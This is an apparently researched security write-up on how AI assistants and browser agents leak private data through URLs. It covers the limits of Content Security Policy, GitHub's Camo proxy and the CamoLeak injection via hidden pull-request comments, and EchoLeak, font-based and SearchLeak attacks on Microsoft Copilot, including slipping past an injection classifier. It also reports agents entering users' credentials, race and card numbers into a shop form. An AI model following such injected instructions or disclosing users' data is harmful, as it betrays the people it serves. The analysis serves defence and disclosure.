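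Removing known tracking parameters does not stop an attacker from leaking data through a URL that an AI agent loads. A tracker's parameter names are predictable because its own scripts have to recognise them on the next site. An attacker only has to read the server log, so the data can be under any parameter name, in the path or in a subdomain. Deleting every query string would break search pages and many ordinary links, and data could still leak through the rest of the address.

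The private data would also be hard to recognise by its form. Randall and colleagues discarded values made of ordinary words because these rarely identify a person, but in a composed address, ordinary words may be a sentence from someone's email. Their main test doesn't carry over either, because it relies on the same value reappearing when the same user returns, and an attacker may need only one request.

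Partitioned storage and Safari's deletion rules limit what a tracker can remember about a browser. They would keep an attacker from recognising the same user later, but they don't protect data that has already reached the attacker in the address of a request.

### Where lists still help

Blocklists remain useful against destinations that many attackers share, such as public request-logging services. Programmers use these services for debugging, but anyone can obtain an address and read the requests that arrive there. Their domain names are well known, and a mail assistant has little reason to contact them, so blocking them would rarely disrupt its work. This removes an easy way to collect data, although an attacker with a private server can avoid the block.

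Lists of phishing and malware sites help for the same reason, and they are more dependable than asking a model to judge an address. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) took malicious sites from public blocklists, added reassuring text to other parts of their addresses, and asked 12 language models whether to accept them, with a warning to look out for attacks. Depending on the model, the disguised addresses were accepted 32.9% to 99.9% of the time. These figures don't predict how a current agent would do, because the models are old (GPT-4o was one of them) and the researchers had revised the disguises that worked too rarely. But software that compared only the domain with the public lists would have caught these addresses, because the added text didn't change the domain.

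Google's link check for Gemini uses Safe Browsing data in this way, outside the model. Agent browsers don't always have the same protection. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, sent eight commercial agents to a harmless test page on the Safe Browsing list. Six showed no warning: ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet, Amazon's Nova Act, Browserbase's Director, Browser Use, and Google's own Project Mariner. Anthropic's two products, Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome, showed one because they left the underlying browser's warnings in place.

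The researchers reported this to all six developers in October 2025. Perplexity had fixed it by early December. Google and Amazon were still investigating when they last replied, OpenAI and Browserbase dismissed the report, and Browser Use did not respond.

### Tracking protection in agent browsers

Ukani and colleagues also tested whether the eight agents protected their users from ordinary trackers. They compared each agent with the browser it was built on, using Chrome as the standard for agents built on Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, and counted only weaknesses that the agent added. Across 15 privacy and security tests, they found 30 weaknesses, with at least two in every product, though seven of the 30 were only that the agent had to send page contents to a model on someone else's servers.

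In the tracker-blocking test, the agents visited a page that tries to load advertisements, analytics tools and error-monitoring scripts. Only Comet, which uses Brave's blocking software, blocked more than Chrome does without extensions. It stopped all the analytics and error-monitoring files and some banners. The other seven agents blocked no more than plain Chrome, but the researchers did not count this as a weakness because the agents had not made protection worse. Oddly, the researchers report no extra blocking from Browser Use in this test, although one of its two versions loads uBlock Origin.

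Nova Act and Browser Use separated trackers' storage between sites less thoroughly than Chrome, and Browser Use did so even when it ran in the user's own copy of Chrome. Project Mariner did better than Chrome and partitioned third-party cookies by default. Comet and Browser Use removed some tracking parameters from links.

Good tracker blocking would not have prevented the most serious leaks in the study. The researchers gave the agents personal details of an invented user and asked them to find the cheapest shoes on a shopping site. One shop's page showed the price but offered a discount in return for personal information. Claude Computer Use and Director filled in details from an earlier message, including the user's login credentials, sexual orientation and race. Director also entered a credit card number. The information went to the site the agent was visiting, so there was no third party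 for a tracker list to block.

Partitioned storage doesn't prevent this kind of leak either. It keeps one site's cookies away from another, but what the agent reads on both sites ends up in the same model context. *AgentTell* (2026) studies cases where, without any prompt injection, an agent learns something private on one website and reveals it through its actions on a second, even though the user has forbidden this and the task doesn't require it.

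## Content Security Policy: what it blocks and what it leaves open

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that lists the hosts from which a web page may load each type of resource. The browser blocks loads from all other hosts, whereas a browser with a blocklist allows any host that isn't listed. The website's developers write the CSP list, so it protects every visitor without requiring an extension, but only on that site's pages.

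### Why websites use CSP

Mozilla researchers described CSP in 2010 as a way to limit attacks in which an outsider inserts content into someone else's web page. The best-known kind is cross-site scripting, where the inserted content is a script. A forum might display a comment without removing the script inside it. Visitors' browsers treat this script like the forum's own, so it can read the page and often the cookie that keeps the visitor logged in. The script can send the cookie out by creating an image whose address contains it, because the browser requests that address to load the image.

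A policy can stop this attack at two points. If the policy restricts scripts, the browser by default ignores any script written directly into the page and runs only script files from listed hosts. If the attacker's code runs anyway, the browser still refuses to load the image unless the policy lists its host. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, describes CSP as an extra layer of defence, which developers should use in addition to filtering what strangers submit.

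The code-hosting site GitHub adopted CSP early. *GitHub's CSP journey* (2016) explains that the site's first policy restricted scripts, stylesheets and plugins but let images load from anywhere, so injected markup could still send data out. Three years later, the policy blocked everything by default and listed the permitted hosts for images, connections made by scripts, and forms.

### How the browser reads a policy

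A policy is a series of directives separated by semicolons. Each directive has a name followed by the sources it permits. A source can be a host, a host with all its subdomains (`*.images.example`), `'self'` for the page's own site, or `'none'`. Four directives matter most for leaks:

| Directive | What it limits | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| `default-src` | Resource types that have no directive of their own | Those types may load from anywhere |
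| `img-src` | Images | `default-src` applies |
| `connect-src` | Connections that scripts open, such as background requests | `default-src` applies |
| `form-action` | Where forms may send their contents | Forms may send them anywhere |

Suppose `chat.example` sends this header with its page:

`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src images.example`

The browser would handle three requests as follows:

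- **An image from `images.example`:** `img-src` lists the host, so the browser loads the image.
- **An image from `attacker.example`:** `img-src` does not list the host, so the browser refuses and sends nothing.
- **A script's attempt to send data to `images.example`:** The policy has no `connect-src`, so `default-src` applies. That permits only `chat.example`, so the browser refuses, although it would load an image from the same host.

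A specific directive replaces `default-src` instead of adding to it, so this policy also blocks images from `chat.example`. The policy doesn't restrict forms.

One loose directive can let data out even if the rest of the policy is strict. W3C gives the example of a policy that sets `default-src` to `'none'` but permits images from any host, so data can be sent to any host by putting it in an image's address. A policy without `default-src` can't prevent leaks either, because some types of request have no directive of their own.

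The browser compares the address's scheme (such as HTTPS), host and port with the policy, and also the path if the policy contains one, but it ignores the query string. After a redirect, it checks the new host but not the path. Some browsers once skipped this check, and a researcher used that bug to run a Flash file on GitHub from a host that the policy did not permit.

### Whether CSP was meant to stop leaks

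The 2010 paper promised that information visitors gave to a site would reach only that site and the hosts it had authorised. The standard that followed was less clear about preventing exfiltration. *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) found only one mention of exfiltration in the standard's second version, and documented disagreement among researchers and browser developers over how to interpret the standard.

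Some researchers had built security tools on the assumption that CSP stops leaks. Van Acker's earlier framework, SandPass, relied on CSP to cut untrusted password-meter code off from the network. Adam Barth, however, wrote on a W3C mailing list that nobody would ever close every channel for leaks and that it wasn't worth trying. In 2014, Mike West, an editor of the standard, did not want to give up entirely on using CSP to prevent leaks.

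The argument resumed when Weiss (2024), in *CSP and data exfiltration*, proposed making leak prevention an explicit goal of CSP. Google's Artur Janc objected that partial protection fails if an attacker can run scripts in a page. Browsers would have to control every kind of network request and every way for one page to pass data to another. They would also have to control covert signals, such as changes in processor load that a second page can measure, and Janc knew of no realistic way to do that. A developer of Artifacts, the feature of Anthropic's Claude that runs code the model writes, replied that closing the ordinary channels would still make attacks much harder.

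Browser developers now mostly agree with the sceptics. West later wrote in *Exfiltration mitigation through connection allowlists* that CSP is not designed to prevent exfiltration and doesn't do so in practice. W3C's draft still doesn't list leak prevention as a goal, but a later passage explains how a policy can reduce leaks. Janc's objection is strong when an attacker can run scripts but weaker when the attacker can only add an image, because most of the channels he listed require a script.

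### Leaks through prefetching

Van Acker and colleagues tested one group of channels, those created by prefetching, in detail. Browsers prefetch to save time on what the user may open next. DNS prefetching looks up a host's IP address before the browser needs to connect, and resource prefetching downloads a file in advance.

A DNS lookup can leak data even if the browser never contacts the website. The lookup contains the full host name, including any labels in front of the domain, and eventually reaches the domain's DNS server, where an attacker who runs the server can read it. The CSP standard did not mention DNS lookups, and it was unclear which directive, if any, covered prefetched files.

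The researchers generated a test page for every combination of several settings, such as whether the page used HTTPS, which HTML element triggered the prefetch and how that element got into the page. The policy permitted scripts from the page's own site and nothing else. Each page tried to send a unique identifier and stayed open for five seconds while the researchers watched their own DNS and web servers for it.

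All twelve desktop and mobile browsers tested leaked data, one of them only under certain conditions. But Internet Explorer, its mobile version and UCBrowser did not support CSP, so their results can't be used to judge how well CSP works. The other nine all leaked through DNS lookups when the attacker could insert HTML, and all except the two versions of Safari also sent complete web requests to the attacker's server.

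Websites could only partly control this. Browsers that automatically looked up the hosts in a page's links did so by default only on unencrypted pages, and a site could turn this off with a separate header. But a page can also contain an explicit instruction to look up a host, and of the browsers that obeyed such instructions, only Firefox let the header override them.

The researchers then crawled the 10,000 most popular domains to see how sites used these features. Of 879,407 pages, 31,364 had a CSP, and only 1,322 of those policies (about 4%) would have stopped an ordinary request to an attacker's domain. On 428 of these pages, automatic DNS prefetching was also off, in every case because of the browser's default for HTTPS. Loose policies were therefore a bigger problem at the time than gaps in the standard, since most policies would not have stopped even a plain image request. Explicit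 DNS prefetching was used by 42.3% of domains, so browsers could not have dropped it without slowing many sites down.

### Which of these gaps have closed

Chrome extended Content Security Policy to cover prefetched files. Rosenthal (2023) announced in *Intent to Ship* that Chrome, with a target of version 112, would prefetch a file only if at least one directive in the policy permitted its address. A page can therefore block all prefetching with a policy that contains only `default-src 'none'`. This rule replaced `prefetch-src`, a separate directive that Safari's developers had added but that was never widely adopted.

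Firefox seems to lag behind in using `default-src` to block prefetching. In August 2026, its source code still listed an expected problem with the test for this behavior in web-platform-tests, a suite that browser makers share.

DNS lookups have proved harder to restrict. Van Kesteren (2016) wrote that CSP should cover DNS prefetching and that he did not understand why it didn't already. West (2018) suggested treating prefetching like a connection made by a script, under `connect-src`, but Chrome's 2023 change left DNS prefetching for later. Commenting on Mozilla's *Implement CSP 'webrtc' directive*, a developer of the storage service Peergos named DNS prefetching and WebRTC as the two remaining ways for an untrusted app to get data out of its sandbox.

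DNS lookups can also come from parts of the browser that a page's policy doesn't govern. Marchand reported in *Developer tools leak CSP violations through DNS prefetching* that when Firefox blocked a resource, its developer console displayed a link to the blocked address. Firefox then looked up the link's host, which revealed the block to the attacker. The leak worked only while the developer tools were open, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 128 by turning off DNS prefetching in the browser's own pages.

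### Navigation and WebRTC

A script can also send the browser to a new page and put private data in that page's address. CSP's lists of allowed image and script hosts don't prevent this because they only cover what the current page loads. Of the ways to leave a page, only form submission has its own directive, `form-action`.

W3C drafted a directive called `navigate-to`, which would have let a site list the pages its own pages could navigate to. Chrome and Firefox built experimental versions. *AutoNav* (Eriksson and Sabelfeld, 2020) then found that the directive created new privacy leaks, even for websites that did not use it. Many sites redirect logged-out visitors to a login page. A malicious site could send a visitor to such a site under a policy that permitted either the requested page or the login page, but not both. The malicious site could then tell whether the visitor was logged in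 by checking whether the browser reported a violation.

The lists would also have been hard to write. Eriksson and Sabelfeld built a tool that derived a policy from 80 pages of each website and checked it against 20 others. The policy covered all the links on those 20 pages for only 42% of the websites.

W3C removed the `navigate-to` directive from the CSP draft in September 2022. According to CentralCSP's *navigate-to*, the working group never settled how the directive should treat redirects, and nothing has replaced it.

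WebRTC, a browser technology for direct connections, is used mainly for video calls but can also carry other data. It doesn't use the browser's normal procedure for fetching resources, so neither `connect-src` nor `default-src` covers it. W3C's draft contains a `webrtc` directive that can block it, but according to CentralCSP's *webrtc*, no browser had shipped the directive by mid-2026.

Criminals have already used this gap. In March 2026, the security firm Sansec reported malicious code on a car manufacturer's online shop that stole payment data and sent it out over WebRTC, a channel Sansec had not seen in such an attack before. Sansec told The Hacker News that a shop remains vulnerable even if its policy blocks all unauthorised web requests.

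### The Google Analytics case

CSP can also fail even when the browser enforces it correctly. In 2016, GitHub's policy permitted images from a short list of hosts, including Google Analytics. GitHub asked the security firm Cure53 what an attacker could do by injecting HTML, but no script, into one of GitHub's pages. GitHub published the results in *GitHub's post-CSP journey* (2017).

At the time, Google Analytics commonly recorded events by having the browser load a tiny image. The image's address contained the customer's account number and a description of the event, which could be any text. Särud of the security firm Detectify explained in 2018 that Google did not check whether the account belonged to the website that loaded the image.

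An attacker could therefore open their own Analytics account and insert an image that reports to it. Cure53 combined this with an older trick called dangling markup, in which the attacker leaves out the closing quotation mark after the image's address. The browser then treats everything up to the next quotation mark as part of the address and sends it to Google, and the attacker can read any private text it contains in their Analytics account. On GitHub, this text could include the secret tokens that protect a user's forms from forgery.

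GitHub switched to a version of Google Analytics that reports through scripts. The `connect-src` directive in GitHub's policy already let scripts contact the Google Analytics host, so GitHub could remove the host from `img-src`, which stopped injected images from reaching it. An attacker who managed to run a malicious script could still reach it.

Cure53 found a similar problem with the profile-picture service Gravatar, which could forward part of a request to an address chosen by the attacker. GitHub now loads those pictures through its own image proxy, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed.

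HUMAN Security counted 17,000 sites that permitted Google Analytics among the 210,000 domains that used CSP in March 2020. Google's host is the same for every customer, and the account number is in the query string, which the browser ignores when it checks an address against the policy. A policy therefore can't allow data to go to one Google Analytics account without allowing it to go to all of them. Researchers had described this general weakness in 2012. It applies to any permitted service where an attacker can open an account and read what arrives.

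Särud noted that Chrome had begun to block requests whose URL contains both a line break and characters typical of HTML. This helps against dangling markup, where raw page code ends up in the URL, but does little against a composed URL, which need not contain a line break or HTML characters.

### CSP in a chat window

For a chat assistant that displays markdown in a browser, CSP can block the basic image leak. If the page permits images only from its own site, the browser won't request a markdown image from an attacker's host. As with any allowlist, this block doesn't depend on how the attacker words the prompt.

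Restricting images is more useful for AI agents than for ordinary websites. In an older W3C mailing-list exchange, one participant said that `img-src` almost never improves security, and another replied that attackers had long used images to carry data out. In the 2024 discussion, Janc argued that an attacker who can't run scripts generally can't get a page's secrets into a request, except through techniques such as dangling markup. With prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need a script because the model puts the secrets into the image's address.

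If the chat window displays only text, links and images, the model can't use WebRTC or make the browser navigate by script. The main remaining risks are links that the user clicks and hosts that the policy permits. A developer therefore has to know who controls each permitted host and what it does with a request. In the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data through permitted hosts that would fetch other addresses. Salesforce's policy for its agent interface still permitted an expired domain, which researchers could register to receive the data (Willison, 2025).

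An interface that runs code written by a model needs stronger protection. Artifacts puts such code in a separate frame with a CSP, but its developer pointed out in 2024 that the model might copy private details from the conversation into the code, which could then send them out through a gap the CSP leaves open. According to Helme's *Connection Allowlist*, Chrome's developers have designed a separate header for such cases, also called Connection Allowlist, that covers all types of connections and blocks WebRTC by default.

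CSP gives little control over an agent that operates a browser, because each website's policy covers only that site's pages. A mail service can limit what its pages load, but it can't stop the agent from opening another site with text from an email in the URL. If an attacker runs that site, its policy will permit whatever the attacker needs. Under W3C's CSP draft, a page's policy also should not interfere with browser extensions, so a site can't rely on CSP to restrict an agent that runs as an extension.

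CSP has no effect on requests from an agent's server. The browser applies a page's policy to requests made by that page, but a fetch tool on the provider's server connects directly to the address the model supplies, without loading the chat page or reading its CSP header. The policy also doesn't cover code in a remote sandbox or a chat company's server that fetches link previews. An assistant with a strict CSP in its chat window can therefore still leak the same data through its fetch tool, unless the provider also limits where its servers may connect.

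## GitHub's signed image proxy and the Copilot Chat leak of 2025

GitHub users put images from other websites into comments and README files, which introduce software projects, but GitHub's Content Security Policy permits images from only a few hosts. GitHub therefore serves these images through Camo, an image proxy on a domain that it owns and its policy permits. Camo fetches an image only if GitHub has signed the image's address. In 2025, a security researcher used Camo to get private data out of GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot Chat, without forging a signature.

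### From browser warnings to privacy

GitHub built the proxy in 2010 to get rid of a browser warning. It had secured its pages to stop attackers from taking over logged-in users' sessions, but some comments contained images from unencrypted sites, so browsers warned of mixed content, meaning a secure page with insecure parts. GitHub's *Sidejack Prevention Phase 3* (2010) explains that GitHub rewrote the addresses of these images so that browsers requested them from GitHub over HTTPS, and a small proxy program fetched the originals. This removed the warning, but the connection between GitHub and the image's host was still unencrypted.

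In January 2014, weeks after Gmail introduced its own proxy, GitHub began to send HTTPS images through Camo too, although these had never caused a warning. GitHub gave privacy as the reason in *Proxying User Images* (2014), since other services would no longer receive details about the reader's browser. GitLab, a competitor, later adopted the idea and recommends a similar program, go-camo, to organisations that run a public GitLab server, so that nobody can collect readers' IP addresses by posting an image.

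A proxy also creates a risk, because it serves strangers' files from a domain that the website controls. GitHub (2014) recorded in its bug bounty notes that Camo at first checked only that a file's declared type began with "image". A researcher bypassed this check and could run a script on the proxy's domain. GitHub replaced the check with a strict list of permitted types and moved the proxy to a domain outside GitHub.com.

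### How Camo signs an address

Suppose someone posts a comment containing an image from `pictures.example`. Camo handles it as follows:

1. When GitHub turns the comment's markdown into a web page, it computes a signature for the image's address.
2. GitHub replaces the address with a new one on Camo's host, which contains the signature and the original address.
3. The reader's browser requests the new address from Camo.
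4. Camo computes the signature again from the original address. If the two match, it fetches the image and passes it on. Otherwise it refuses.

The signature is a short code that GitHub computes from the address and a secret key. If any character of the address changes, the code no longer matches, and only someone with the key can compute the correct one.

The new address looks scrambled because GitHub writes the original in hexadecimal, but anyone can convert it back. Only the signature protects it.

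The documentation in GitHub's *camo* lists clearing stored copies, banning images and limiting how often people request them as purposes of the signatures, but not preventing data leaks. The signatures became essential for that once GitHub's Content Security Policy restricted which hosts images could load from. Without them, Camo would be a relay, a permitted host that fetches any address it is given, including those on hosts that are not permitted. An attacker who injected an image into a GitHub page could then have sent text from that page to any server through Camo.

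Signatures block this attack because text captured from the page changes the address, and the attacker has no valid signature for the new address. The same applies when a language model writes private data into an address. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't compute the signature, and a prompt injection can't make it reveal the key.

### Gravatar and addresses known in advance

GitHub's 2016 policy still permitted images from Gravatar, which could relay data to other servers. A website can give Gravatar the address of a fallback image for people who have no profile picture. Cure53 found that Gravatar fetched this image through a proxy that did not require a signature. An attacker could therefore use a fallback address on their own server and include captured text in it.

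GitHub noticed that its servers always had the complete Gravatar address before sending a page, so they could sign it. By January 2017 it had moved all Gravatar pictures to Camo and removed Gravatar's hosts from its list of allowed image sources. It solved a similar problem with Google Analytics separately.

GitHub's engineers wrote that nobody could inject a working Camo address "unless you know the entire URL before it was injected". They did not consider this exception a danger. The attacks they were studying captured text that the attacker did not yet know, so an address containing that text could not have been signed beforehand.

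This reasoning holds for injected images. An image with a fixed address loads the same file whatever secrets the page contains, so it reveals no more than a tracking pixel does. But the reasoning assumes that nothing reads the secrets and then chooses among several signed addresses, which a chat assistant can do.

### CamoLeak

Copilot Chat answers questions about code on GitHub and can read any private project that its user can open. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security firm Legit Security found a way to make it leak data from those projects. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a common scale for the severity of vulnerabilities.

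Mayraz placed instructions in the description of a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. He put them in a hidden comment, an official GitHub feature for text that should not appear on the displayed page. The project's owner received the usual notification, but it did not show the hidden text. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot read the instructions and followed them with that user's permissions.

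Mayraz first had Copilot write private code into a link, but the user would have had to click it. An image would load without a click, but GitHub's policy blocked images from his server, and Camo would have refused any address that Copilot composed. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* reports that GitHub fixed an earlier image leak, in the assistant's version for the code editor VS Code, by disabling markdown images from untrusted domains. Such a rule does not stop images that come through Camo, because GitHub owns Camo's domain.

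Mayraz's solution was to prepare a set of images whose addresses GitHub had already signed. This required no break-in, since GitHub signs outside image addresses for anyone who submits markdown. None of the addresses contained private data. The hidden instructions made Copilot choose among the images according to the private text it had read. When the browser loaded them, Camo accepted the signatures and fetched each image from Mayraz's server. He could reconstruct the text from which images Camo requested and in what order. The images were transparent, so the user did not see them in the chat.

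In one demonstration, Mayraz obtained the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from a private project. In another, he had Copilot search all of the victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service and leak what it found. The OECD entry *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, which lists press coverage from 8 October 2025 on, classifies the case as an incident with actual harm. But the leaks Mayraz documented were his own demonstrations, so they don't show that criminals used the flaw.

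### How much the choice of images can reveal

If an attacker has 100 signed addresses, each image the model displays can leak at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. An access key of 40 characters, with 64 possibilities for each, contains 240 bits, so leaking it would take at least 37 images. One composed address of 2,000 characters can hold 12,000 bits, which would take about 1,800 images to leak with the signed addresses.

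The signatures therefore made the leak much slower, but they do little to protect a company whose code contains passwords and keys. A single chat reply has room for 37 invisible images.

The real rate is lower than this limit. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of what websites can learn from an agent's choice of pages, gives the same limit for a choice among addresses and names the main sources of error. An agent may pick the wrong address, and requests may arrive out of order when software sends several at once. With Camo, the model also has to copy long signed addresses exactly, because Camo rejects an address with even one wrong character in the signed part. Mayraz gives no success rates, so it's hard to say how much these errors slowed him down.

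### What GitHub changed

GitHub fixed the flaw on 14 August 2025. According to Legit Security, it did this by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub told Mayraz it had disallowed the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information. The two descriptions are compatible, since a chat window that displays no images sends no requests to Camo.

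This was probably the right fix. GitHub did not have to work out which sequences of images were suspicious, and Camo could keep serving images in README files and comments. Copilot can no longer show diagrams or screenshots in its answers, but people mostly use it to explain and write code, which rarely requires a picture.

Turning off images does not make Copilot less likely to follow hidden instructions. In another of Mayraz's tests, hidden instructions made Copilot recommend a malicious software package to a different user, and that attack needed no image. His original link would still leak data if a user clicked it, unless GitHub restricts links separately.

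### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a Camo address proves that GitHub made the address, but not that the image's host is trustworthy, because GitHub signs addresses for people it doesn't know.

In CamoLeak, a valid signature also meant that Copilot had not composed the address during the conversation. GitHub signed addresses in markdown that users submitted, and Copilot could not get new ones signed while it wrote a reply. If the chat software had put Copilot's replies through the same rewriting step as a README file, GitHub would have signed composed addresses too, and the signatures would have been useless against leaks. A developer who copies Camo's design for an assistant therefore has to keep the model's output away from the signing step.

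A signature also can't prove that the choice of address is independent of private data. A README's author picks the images before anyone reads the file, so the selection can't depend on a reader's private projects, whereas the model picks the images in a chat reply after it has read those projects. Checking each address separately can't detect a leak, because each one is harmless by itself and the information is in the selection and order. To rule out such a leak, GitHub would have to set the whole list of images, including their order, before the model reads anything private.

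The safeguard that OpenAI uses, fetching only addresses already known to be public, leaves the same gap.

### Fetching every image in advance

GitHub could also have let Copilot display images but hidden from the attacker which ones it chose. As with early loading in email, Camo would fetch each image once, when GitHub first signs its address, and show the stored copy from then on. Copilot's choice could still depend on private data, but only GitHub would see it.

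Camo would have to fetch an image whenever GitHub signs its address. Fetching images only when someone stores a comment or a README file would not be enough, because GitHub also signs addresses in markdown that programs submit for conversion, even if no one publishes the text.

The image's owner has some control over Camo's existing cache, so it does not work this way. GitHub advises people whose images change often to set their servers to forbid caching, so that Camo fetches the current version. An attacker can do the same on their own server. Mayraz's demonstration also included a step to keep caching from blocking repeated requests.

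Camo would have to ignore the owner's caching instructions and refresh its copies on a fixed schedule, regardless of who views them, to close this gap. Images that show live information, such as whether a program's latest tests passed, would then often be out of date. GitHub would also have to download and store many images that nobody looks at, although Camo's default limit of 5 megabytes per image would reduce the bandwidth and storage needed.

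A weaker measure is to fetch each image when someone first displays it and never again. Embrace The Red similarly suggests that OpenAI's safeguard store each response for a few minutes or bar the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Such limits make a leak harder but do not stop it. If the model can display any selection from 100 images in any order, and each reaches the attacker's server at most once, the sequence of requests can still carry about 526 bits, enough for two of the 240-bit access keys. If the requests arrive in random order, the attacker learns only which images the model selected, which is at most 100 bits. Both totals grow with the number of addresses the attacker has had signed.

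Liang and colleagues tested prefetching on web-browsing agents. Their defence downloads everything a page links to, regardless of what the user has asked, and lets the agent choose from the local copies. If the agent needs something else, the defence mixes that request with unrelated ones and shuffles the order.

To test the defence, the researchers had an observer guess the subject of the user's question from the agent's requests. They scored the guesses by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of the question they covered. The defence lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.39, while four existing defences for agents lowered it by at most 0.03. The observer still found 91% of the concepts in the question, because the defence had fetched the relevant pages along with others. But only 29% of the guesses were right, compared with 87% without the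 defence.

With the defence, the agents downloaded 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages, and the model processed 1.1 to 1.3 times as much text. Some information probably still leaked, because in a separate test with one agent, guesses based only on the general subject area scored about 0.13, well below 0.39. The later requests are a likely source, since they include pages the agent chose because of the user's question. Camo would not need such requests, because GitHub knows every address it has signed.

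## Microsoft 365 Copilot: permitted hosts that fetch on request

GitHub's proxy refused any URL that GitHub had not signed. Several Microsoft services fetched URLs without such a check, and Microsoft's policies for its Copilot assistants permitted the hosts that ran these services. Researchers repeatedly used the services as relays.

### Bing Chat's fix of 2023

In April 2023, Johann Rehberger reported that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, displayed markdown images from any host. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a comment or advertisement on a web page could make the assistant leak other text from the same page, along with a summary of the conversation. In his demonstration, the image appeared only after two more turns, so a user would have had little reason to connect it with the page.

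Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. His earlier tests no longer worked, at least partly because of a new Content Security Policy (CSP). The policy allowed images from four Bing hosts, which Bing Chat needed to show pictures it had generated. Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and fix this kind of leak.

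### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's own data. It searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats, and gives the model whatever seems relevant. Only employees can use it, but an outsider can get text to the model by emailing one of them.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let one email make Copilot leak anything in its context, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files. The recipient only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. They didn't have to open the email or click on anything. To make retrieval likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many common workplace topics, as the team's head explains in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. EchoLeak got past four defences.

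Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the email's human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but a request to a colleague and an instruction to Copilot can use the same words.

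Copilot also removed external links from its answers so that users could not click on an address containing their data. But Markdown has more than one notation for links, and the filter missed a rarer one, which the chat window still turned into a working link.

The removal of external images failed for the same reason, and an image loads without a click. A filter that searches for dangerous markup can miss it whenever the filter parses the text differently from the software that displays it.

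The remaining obstacle was the CSP, which stopped the browser from loading images from the researchers' server. Bing Chat's policy had permitted four hosts, but the Copilot policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a domain. Fourteen entries appear twice, which suggests that people added to the list without reviewing all of it.

The researchers searched the permitted hosts for one that would forward a request. They found a SharePoint function that fetched outside content, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They also found a Teams service without this condition. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy permitted, and the request contained an address on the researchers' server with the private data in it. The Teams server then requested that address, which sent the data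 to the researchers' server.

The attack worked because the Teams server made the second request itself, so the browser's policy did not apply to it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a comment on Ravia's article of the same title, calls the Teams service an open redirect. An open redirect would have sent the browser to the new address, and the browser would have checked the new host against the policy and blocked the request.

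### How Microsoft fixed EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the timeline:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Security builds a working demonstration and reports it to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft makes initial repairs |
| May | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim Security disclose the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 |

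*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ravia says that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began stripping the overlooked notation and embedded images from incoming external content. It also reportedly gave companies options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts. Those options work against any injected email, however the attacker words it, but they also stop Copilot from helping with mail from customers or suppliers.

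Reddy and Gujral also propose separating outside text from internal documents within the prompt and telling the model not to follow commands in the outside text. Ravia describes the core problem as a "scope violation", in which an email from outside makes the model use internal data. Willison sees this as ordinary prompt injection and doubts that it needs a new name. If he is right, these measures make an attack less likely to succeed but don't reliably prevent it.

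### A looser rule for fonts

EchoLeak needed a relay because the CSP blocked images from the attacker's server. In October 2025, Rehberger reported a way to leak data from Copilot without one. A new preview in Copilot displayed web pages inside the chat. It removed image tags, but a page's stylesheet can also load fonts. A CSP has a separate directive for fonts, and Copilot's let the browser request one from Rehberger's server. In his demonstration, a shared Word document made Copilot find an email and put its contents into a font's URL.

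The policy also varied with the site that displayed Copilot, so protection differed between Excel, SharePoint and the main chat. Some lists included test systems, and some entries contained what looked like employees' user names. Embrace The Red concludes that CSP is not a reliable security boundary across the Copilot products.

Rehberger also showed that an attacker could store the instruction in Copilot's long-term memory, so passwords the user entered in later conversations also leaked. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025 and finished fixing the font leak on 5 March 2026.

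### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the next relay, which was in Bing, and an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that used it. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft page that, like many search pages, accepted a query in its address. Copilot treated the query as an instruction, so someone who clicked the attacker's link started a search of their own mailbox without typing anything.

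The instruction made Copilot put the title of an email into the address of an image. To guard against dangerous markup, Microsoft's software wrapped each answer so that the browser would show any markup as plain text, but it did this only once the answer was complete. Until then, the browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it and requested the image as soon as the tag appeared, so the request went out before the software wrapped the answer.

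The CSP would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it permitted all of Bing. Bing lets people search with a picture, and its server downloads the picture from whatever address the user supplies. The image request therefore went to Bing, and Bing's server passed the email's title to the attacker. In Varonis's example, the title contained a six-digit security code.

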